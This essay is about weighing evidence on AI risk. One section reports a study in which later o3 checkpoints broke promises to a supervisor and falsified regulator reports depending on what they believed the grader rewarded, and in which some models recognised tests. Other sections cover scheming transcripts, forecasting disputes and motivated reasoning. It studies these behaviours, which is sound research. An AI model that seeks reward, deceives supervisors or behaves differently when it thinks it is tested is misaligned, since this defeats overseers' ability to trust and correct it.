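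They think researchers studying ape language made three mistakes that researchers studying AI scheming should avoid. The ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to their subjects, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. For example, a chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Washoe may have been making a new compound word, or may have noticed some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace had hoped to teach another chimpanzee, Nim, to form sentences. In 1979, he and his colleagues studied videos of Nim and found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

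A transcript in which an AI model writes that it will deceive its supervisor can mislead in similar ways. You may not know how many transcripts the researchers read before they found it, the same problem as with the best of twenty diet analyses. The prompt may have hinted at the behaviour, as Nim's teachers did. The model may also have picked up the language of plotting from fiction, and might have acted the same way without writing that way.

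There are two good replies to the comparison with ape research. If the question is whether a model *can* deceive someone to reach a goal, a single well-documented case may be enough, even though it doesn't show how often this happens. AI researchers can also run the same model thousands of times, change one sentence in its instructions, and compare it with an earlier version of itself, none of which ape researchers could do. These replies justify careful experiments, but they don't make an anecdote stronger evidence.

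Tests of today's models also may not apply to later ones. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that Apollo Research, known for its tests of scheming, was making such tests its second priority. It now mainly wants to understand whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, which tests of current models can't show by themselves. This amounts to asking for a theory, so it is close to the third complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp*.

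None of this shows that AI systems don't scheme. If a few striking transcripts made you more worried and you then learned that they were weak evidence, you should go back to being about as worried as you were before you read them. You would need other evidence to justify being less worried than that.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct experiment tests whether trained models come to aim at reward. In reinforcement learning (RL), an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that aims for high scores and one that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so good behaviour in those cases can't show which aim a model has.

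Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They trained two copies of a model on separate sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are swapped. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the users, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

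The documents have to include both the grader's preference and the users'. In early trials, the team taught models only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that started to use the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please its users. The team also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a contrast as a test and gave the users what they wanted.

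To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for the grader and leadership versions on all four sets of coding tasks. For the user version, it was right on one set but slightly favoured the grader on the other three. The team suspects that this version was poorly trained, and notes that the original model already leaned toward the grader. Either way, a single measurement of how far a model favours its grader deserves less trust than a change measured the same way over time.

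The main experiment measured such a change across four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of an RL run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each version to cover every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law with three features of coding style. Later versions sided with the grader more, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership. If later versions had simply been better at absorbing documents, those conflicts should have produced larger effects too.

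Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

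The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents that said the grader wanted task completion changed very little. The documents that said it wanted honesty had the big effect. A developer who saw only the 9% would think the model was trustworthy, although its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

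This work avoids most of the ape researchers' mistakes. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how behaviour changes when beliefs change, so they don't have to guess at a human-like motive. They predicted the direction of the trend from a theory about RL, and they counted about 300 attempts per condition in the honesty test. They include some vivid transcripts but label them as cherry-picked, and their conclusions don't rest on them.

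The evidence is still limited. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was smaller and the results were mixed. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents. The team examined several other explanations, such as longer reasoning in the later versions, and none accounted for the trend, but there may be others. If you think some unnoticed difference between the versions had a 20% chance of producing these results anyway, the results can favour the reward-seeking explanation by a factor of at most 5, by the same rule that limits Bem's evidence for precognition.

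The results are also about reward-seeking, which is different from power-seeking. They support one part of the argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which predicts that some systems will behave well only while they expect supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. But a model may pursue a high score as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other goal, and the method can't tell which. Only in the second case would the model have much reason to wait for a better opportunity. The results should therefore considerably change the view of someone who thought that trained models never aim at reward, but they have much less bearing on whether AI systems will try to take control.

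### A theory of how traits spread in training

The newest formal work is about why a trait like reward-seeking becomes more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to let researchers test arguments that they have so far mostly made in words.

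A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), does something similar with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with success / average success

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and in 20 of them it reasons about what the grader will check. Those 20 succeed 60% of the time and the other 80 succeed 40% of the time, which makes 12 successes with the trait and 32 without it. If the next round copies only the successful answers, the trait's share rises from 20% to 12/44, or about 27%. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance of 0.032 divided by the average success rate of 0.44 is about 0.07. The trait spread because it was correlated with success, even though the grader didn't test for it.

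*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests the equation in RL on small language models. In an experiment with an artificial trait correlated with reward, the equation closely tracked the trait's rise. The trait couldn't spread when no answers had it to begin with.

The equation would have been just as accurate if reasoning about the grader had lowered the success rate. With the two success rates reversed, the trait's share would have fallen from 20% to 14%. So neither a proof of the equation nor an experiment confirming it shows whether reward-seeking will spread. Answering that also requires measuring how often models show it and how much it helps them. Similarly, van der Weij and colleagues have checked their framework on several models and training methods, which is a reason to trust it as a measuring tool, but a sceptic about reward-seeking can accept it without changing their mind.

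A prediction is more useful here because it could turn out to be false. The framework predicts that if total compute stays the same, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis from a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

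To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training, and each round in which a strategy works makes it 1% more common relative to the others. At the start, a trick that works in only one environment is 1,000 times as common there as reward-seeking, which works everywhere. With a single environment, both grow equally fast and the trick stays ahead. If the rounds are split equally among ten environments, the trick works in only 100 of them and grows 2.7-fold. Reward-seeking works in all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, so it easily overtakes the trick.

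As a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, this depends on the assumption that reward-seeking carries over from one environment to the next much better than local tricks do. If a model learns to please the grader on coding tasks but doesn't do so on medical questions, reward-seeking also gets only 100 rounds in each environment and never catches up. The commenter also wanted the formal model to include some cost.

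Other toy models suggest different things to measure. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's traits before RL affect what RL amplifies, including cases in which common traits get a growing advantage. If that effect is strong, a model that starts out well-intentioned may stay that way even in varied training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that training could favour for the same reason. Another is wanting to be the kind of model that developers deploy. It also argues that it is far from certain any of these motivations will arise.

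The results for o3 don't settle whether the variety of training affects reward-seeking, because the later versions had more training, but not necessarily more varied training. Researchers could test this better by training copies of one model for the same total amount, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then measuring reward-seeking with contrasting documents. They would also need to check that every copy remembered the documents, because the copies with varied training would seem less reward-seeking than they were if they remembered the documents less well.

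Suppose such a test has an 80% chance of finding more reward-seeking after varied training if the prediction is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. We can use these invented figures to work out how much people with different starting views should update on each result.

| Confidence in the prediction before the test | If reward-seeking rises with variety | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, 20% | 40% | 7% |
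| Undecided, 50% | 73% | 22% |
| Believer, 80% | 91% | 53% |

One test wouldn't make a sceptic and a believer agree, but either result should noticeably change both their views. If the rise then appeared in larger models and in tasks unlike those used in training, a sceptic would need a new reason to doubt the prediction. If it kept failing to appear in models that clearly remembered the documents, a believer should give up the prediction, even though the mathematics behind it would still be correct.

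## Turn disputes about AI risk into forecasts

People who disagree about reward-seeking can agree on an experiment that will soon show who was right, but no such test exists for whether AI will wipe out humanity this century. Much of the case for worrying also consists of arguments with many steps, such as those that start from the power-seeking theorems. Both sides can still estimate the probability and look for earlier events that should change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions about policy questions, tried this in 2023.

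### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting short-term events, and two were experts on AI risk or related subjects. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder and by the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

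They spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and discussing them online and in video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
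| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance that AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither side came close to persuading the other, and events outside the project explain part of the change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, according to the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to give AI risk more attention after GPT-4's release. A version of the report appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

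The concerned group moved 250 times as far as the sceptics in percentage points. But evidence multiplies odds, and the two groups' odds changed by similar proportions. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, while the sceptics' odds rose by a fifth. These are group medians, so some individuals may have moved much further.

### The best short-term cruxes

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe the most on average. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics mostly didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but they said a real demonstration would shift their views. If nobody had found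 such abilities by 2030, the concerned group would worry less.

Even this question would do little to settle the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap between the sceptic and the concerned participant in the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also found the criteria uneven, because one would take a team of engineers to meet and the others looked much easier.

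The concerned group's best questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes for both groups, though people often argue about them.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that people they trust had learned something new. It is reasonable to rely on experts this way, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, nobody will.

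### Why the arguments moved so few people

After the Institute's earlier tournament on existential risks, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI. The new project was partly a test of this suggestion, and Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against it. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

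Short-term expectations didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The groups differed more about the long run, including how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group assumed that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when humans reached their continents. The concerned group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

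Both groups named the evidence that would change their minds, which people who are just stubborn don't usually do. Several sceptics also called their own forecasts alarmingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance. Stubbornness was still a reasonable suspicion, because the Institute had chosen people who already disagreed strongly and so had probably selected people who were hard to persuade on this subject. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected the concerned group in particular of bias, since its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster could have gone up to 2% with little to lose personally.

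Reasonable people with different priors could also have disagreed this much. Suppose both groups had learned something that doubled the odds of catastrophe. The sceptics' estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned group's from 25% to 40%, so the gap would have grown even though everyone had updated correctly. At the end of the project, the concerned group's odds were about 200 times the sceptics'. An excellent argument, with a likelihood ratio of 10, would have raised a sceptic's estimate only from 0.12% to about 1.2%.

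However, the median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of only 1.2, so the sceptics evidently didn't think they had heard an argument that good. This fits the third reading, that the arguments were uninformative. Another forum commenter suggested that the concerned side needs more complicated arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics need only point out that nothing like this has happened before. The commenter who suspected bias replied that this was probably right, but that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a very bad sign for it.

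The arguments may also have been informative but already familiar, in which case hearing them again should have changed nothing. Researchers also rarely convert each other, even when they collect new data together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

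Different priors probably explain most of the gap, because the sceptics' answers about the next thousand years suggest that they took the basic worry seriously but expected everything to happen much more slowly. The comparison isn't exact, since the long-run question also counted milder disasters, such as very low human well-being. The cruxes will test stubbornness better, because the participants wrote down in advance how much each answer should change their forecasts. If METR finds the dangerous abilities and the sceptics don't change their forecasts, their priors won't explain why.

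### Does short-term accuracy tell us whom to trust?

If the superforecasters are better at predicting, their low estimate of the risk should count for more. The earlier contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, provides some evidence on whether they are. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts on 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

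Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

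The experts had given each outcome between two and four times the probability the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved in general, so together they may provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but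 this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat formulas that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so the tournament gives us no reason to prefer either side's estimate for 2100. But it isn't strong evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant, because the forecasters differed so little in accuracy that the tournament could easily have missed a real link. Many of the questions were also about unlikely events that didn't happen, and nearly everyone gets such questions right.

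The results weaken one argument for the sceptics, that the superforecasters' track record makes their doubts decisive. On the AI questions with known answers, the superforecasters did worse than the experts. But faster progress in mathematics doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, and both groups in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI by 2100.

### Predictable updating

Someone who isn't convinced by arguments about AI risk may decide to wait and see. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith explains what is wrong with a common version of this policy. If you can already tell that you will be more worried once advanced AI arrives, and that you'll be right to be, you should be more worried now. Carlsmith noticed that seeing new AI systems had made him feel the risk more keenly, although he had expected roughly that kind of progress.

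The rule follows from the laws of probability. If H is the claim and E stands for each thing you might observe, then

P(H) = Σ P(E) × P(H | E)

Your confidence today must equal the average of the confidence levels you might later hold, weighted by how likely you are to hold each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lena gives catastrophe a 5% chance. She thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems will be running most AI research by 2030. If they are, she expects to raise her estimate to 20%, and if they aren't, she expects to lower it to 2%. The average is

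0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

Lena's 5% is therefore inconsistent with her other numbers, and she can't justify keeping all four by saying that she is waiting for evidence. She can raise the 5% to 11%. She can also keep it at 5% by deciding that automated research would justify only 8%, or that the chance of seeing automated research by 2030 is only one in six.

Lena may have to decide before she sees the evidence she would find most persuasive. If a precaution is worth taking at 10%, she should take it now. A sceptic's current estimate should also reflect the chance of revising it later. A sceptic at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to ever justifiably reaching 20%, since 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. A sceptic who sees a 10% chance of reaching 20% should be at 2% or more today.

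The rule allows you to think your estimate is more likely to move in one direction than the other. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant who starts at 25%. There is a 20% chance that a certain question will be answered "yes", which would lower the participant's estimate to 6.2%. Otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. This person will probably become more worried, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by probability, is still 25% because the less likely change is much larger.

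The rule also applies only to future confidence that you expect to be justified. Nina, who finds false claims convincing almost as often as true ones, can predict that the next clever paper will probably convince her. That doesn't give her a reason to believe it in advance, because she knows that her being convinced is only weak evidence that the paper is right. If Lena thinks a frightening demonstration would make her overreact, she should use the estimate she ought to have after seeing it. You can therefore follow Carlsmith's rule while declining to be moved by arguments, but not while ignoring observations you already expect to make.

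### Discounting a thinker by track record

Readers who can't assess an argument often rely on the person making it. In the 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people who worry about AI give too much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the risk.

Garfinkel bases his case on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. A couple of years later, he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a single small project could leap far ahead of the rest of the world. Modern AI has instead come from large companies spending huge amounts on computing power. Garfinkel thinks someone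 who was so confident and so wrong about dramatic technological change deserves less deference on the next such question.

Several replies to Garfinkel are partly persuasive. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, as Garfinkel acknowledges, and people's judgment can improve. Garfinkel also focuses on the failures, while Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that he worried about advanced AI long before most experts took it seriously.

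An invented example shows how much this kind of selection matters. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable, meaning 80% of their bold predictions come true, or unreliable, meaning 30% do. If you pick two of their predictions at random and find that both failed, the chance that the forecaster is reliable falls from 50% to about 8%. If a critic instead searches through ten predictions and shows you two that failed, the chance falls only to about 38%, because even a reliable forecaster would have at least two failures in ten 62% of the time.

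The most important reply is Yudkowsky's: once someone has fully checked an argument, its author's reputation is no further evidence of whether it is right. Garfinkel mostly agrees, since the post is about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, not about the arguments themselves. Readers who can't check the technical case should lower their confidence in Yudkowsky's estimate and return to their prior, but they shouldn't become less worried than they were before they heard of him.

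The same discount should apply to optimists. Superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad deserve somewhat less deference about AI. The tournament also suggests that forecasters' records on short-term questions are weak evidence of who is right about 2100.

### What moved forecasters in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly publishes its forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, so we can compare what happened before each change in them. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using for coding.

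*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) introduced new ways to predict that milestone, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. The team thought its models and evidence had noticeably improved, but its predicted dates hardly moved.

Three months later, the dates had moved a great deal. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with a team of the world's best. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think this AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

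They name a report by METR as the biggest reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

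Observed progress therefore moved them much more than new arguments did, although they didn't observe it directly. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Outside readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's expert judgment as well as its measurements.

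Lifland and colleagues also needed arguments to turn the speed-up into dates. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, and another, based on how much faster employees say AI makes them, gave mid-2028. A reader who trusts METR's estimate but can't judge these models has good reason to expect the milestone sooner, though not much basis for choosing a particular month.

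The speed-up may have another explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on an index of many benchmarks roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later. METR's view is closer to this than it first appears, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025.

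Suppose there was a 25% chance that METR's estimate would come out this high even if AI was contributing much less. The estimate could then favour a large AI contribution by a factor of at most 4, which would raise a 4% probability to no more than about 14%. Lifland and colleagues ended up much higher, so they must either trust METR's estimate more than this or have doubted their own model's 4%. Either could be reasonable. They do think the model was wrong and list possible reasons, but they couldn't settle on one.

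Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, applies something like Carlsmith's rule to everyone who was shocked. People inside the labs had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to short timelines, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. Mowshowitz therefore updated only slightly, and says that anyone who updated a lot must have made an earlier mistake. This is a little too strong, because an event that deserved a 4% chance can still happen. But it's a fair criticism of anyone who ignored those statements and then accepted the same conclusion from METR, unless they had good reason to think the labs were exaggerating.

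The report should change some beliefs more than others. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The report doesn't answer the 2023 participants' question about METR, which was about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, not about how fast research is going. A sceptic who expected humans to stay in charge until 2450 should probably choose an earlier date now, but can still consistently think a catastrophe is unlikely.

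## Test whether your dismissal is motivated

Motivated dismissal means rejecting an argument because you dislike its conclusion, while citing a standard you don't apply to arguments whose conclusions you like. A sceptic who reads METR's report and still thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely may be reasoning well or may just dislike the alternative. The same goes for anyone who sets a paper aside because they can't judge it, because its author may have picked the best of many results, or because that author has been wrong before. These are good reasons if you apply them to every paper.

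Applying a sound rule to only one side is worse than having no rule. Suppose you start at 50% and meet ten papers for a claim and ten against it, each deserving an illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.3 in its own direction. You end at 50% whether you count all twenty or ignore them all. If you ignore only the ten you dislike, you end up 93% confident in the side you prefer, even though you can give a plausible reason for leaving out each paper.

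### Isolated demands for rigour

Alexander, who recommends ignoring some arguments, also wrote the best-known warning about doing it selectively. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), he imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who thought you can't step in the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells ranchers that their cows have changed since they bought them, so the cows are no longer theirs. But he expects the bank to give him back his money. He could consistently give up all property, or treat his theory as an interesting thought and live normally, but he applies it only when it helps him take someone else's cow.

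Alexander's scientific example is a "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. Economists find a benefit with p < 0.05, and the Czar asks for p < 0.01. They deliver that, so he asks for a randomised trial. When they deliver that too, he worries about unpublished failures. Then another team finds a non-significant hint of harm in six Ohio restaurants, and he declares the question closed. Each of his demands is reasonable by itself, so you can detect his bias only by comparing them with the evidence he accepted.

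Different standards aren't always unfair, though. Alexander accuses the journalist Matt Yglesias of requiring humanitarian air strikes to save lives as cheaply as malaria charities do, a test that public television would also fail. Yglesias could answer that bombing people needs a stronger justification than broadcasting television. It's fair to demand more evidence for a claim that is less likely to begin with, or where a mistake would do more harm, if you would demand as much for an equally unlikely or risky claim that you liked.

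### Stopping too early and searching too long

You can also cheat by choosing when to stop looking. In *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007), Yudkowsky starts from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's observation that people ask whether the evidence *compels* them to accept an unwelcome conclusion, but only whether it *allows* them to accept a welcome one. Yudkowsky adds that people stop searching when they like the current answer and keep searching when they don't.

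His example of searching too long is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. He smoked and consulted for tobacco firms. This is a good reason to give his opinion less weight, since he might have said the same thing whatever the truth was, but it doesn't refute the gene theory. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues gave a better answer in 1959, when they pointed out that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers.

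Yudkowsky suggests considering how hard the evidence is to get. You should suspect your motives if you stop at a comfortable conclusion while more evidence is quick and easy to get, or if you postpone an uncomfortable one until someone produces evidence that is slow and difficult to get. Someone like Nina, who is a poor judge of papers, can easily get evidence by emailing a specialist instead of reading another paper. If she won't send the email, her poor judgement doesn't excuse her dismissal of the argument.

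Knowing about biases doesn't protect you from them. Yudkowsky once told his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time, and quickly added that she should apply this to herself too. She said it was great and that she would use it all the time.

### The death-penalty experiment and its successors

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment on uneven standards. The researchers showed 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study compared states before and after they introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One found a deterrent effect and the other didn't. The researchers swapped the results for half of the students, so neither method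 always favoured the same side.

Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and its methods better. Because of the swap, this can't have been an honest preference for one method. After reading both studies, the students also said they held their original views more strongly.

That last finding is the weaker one, because the students estimated their own change of opinion, and later experimenters who measured opinions before and after have often found no such hardening. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, note that newer research had tended to cast doubt on the idea that people resist unwelcome information. In five more recent experiments, more than 10,100 people read factual corrections on 52 issues, and none of the corrections made people believe the error more strongly. People do judge evidence unevenly, but unwelcome facts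 usually move them in the right direction.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge found that participants challenged opposing arguments about gun control and affirmative action but accepted supporting ones uncritically. When participants could choose what to read, they preferred their own side's sources. These effects were strongest among people who knew the most about politics, which suggests that knowing more helps people produce counterarguments.

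In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, a rash got better in 223 people who used a skin cream and worse in 75, while among non-users it got better in 107 and worse in 21. The cream seems to work until you calculate that 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. In another version, the same figures described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns. Skill now helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate people disagreed most. They apparently did the calculation only when they disliked the answer that seemed obvious.

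Later studies have weakened the claim that skilled reasoners are more partisan. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues published a large replication with a pre-specified analysis plan. They found that people again favoured answers that suited their politics, but found no good evidence that numerate people did so more. In three studies, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand separated the effect of party loyalty from the effect of existing beliefs about the facts. Reasoning skill didn't strengthen the effect of party loyalty, but it fairly consistently strengthened that of existing beliefs. A researcher therefore can't assume that being clever makes them fair, and a sceptic can't dismiss clever opponents as just better at fooling themselves.

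### When it is fair to look harder

An unbiased reader would also judge the two death-penalty studies differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you are 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder. You think half of such studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are right half the time. A study that finds deterrence then has a 60% chance of being sound, and one that finds none has a 34% chance. But after reading one of each, you should still be 80% confident. Your opinion gives you a reason to doubt the unwelcome study, but you can't use that doubt to strengthen your opinion. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) argues that even people who evaluate evidence without bias can move further apart in their opinions, but this requires something beyond a preference for agreeable results, such as different background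 beliefs about what the studies mean.

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends people who look harder at unwelcome evidence. He contrasts them with dogmatists, who dismiss anything that contradicts them. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, a dogmatist will absurdly believe whichever one they consulted first. But people in belief polarization experiments seem to pay more attention to opposing evidence, and they are better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion. If you find a real equivocation in an argument, it is still there even if you would have missed it in an argument you liked. Kelly's defence depends on people really becoming more extreme through this closer scrutiny. He returned to the question in *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias* (2022), using newer psychology.

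In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) asks you to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can form a word. If you find a word, you know the answer, but if you don't, you may have missed one, so your confidence should stay near 50%. Each search helps or does no harm, but over many puzzles your average confidence will rise until you are sure that most of them have solutions. Looking for flaws in opposing arguments can work the same way, because finding one raises your confidence a lot and failing to find one lowers it only a little.

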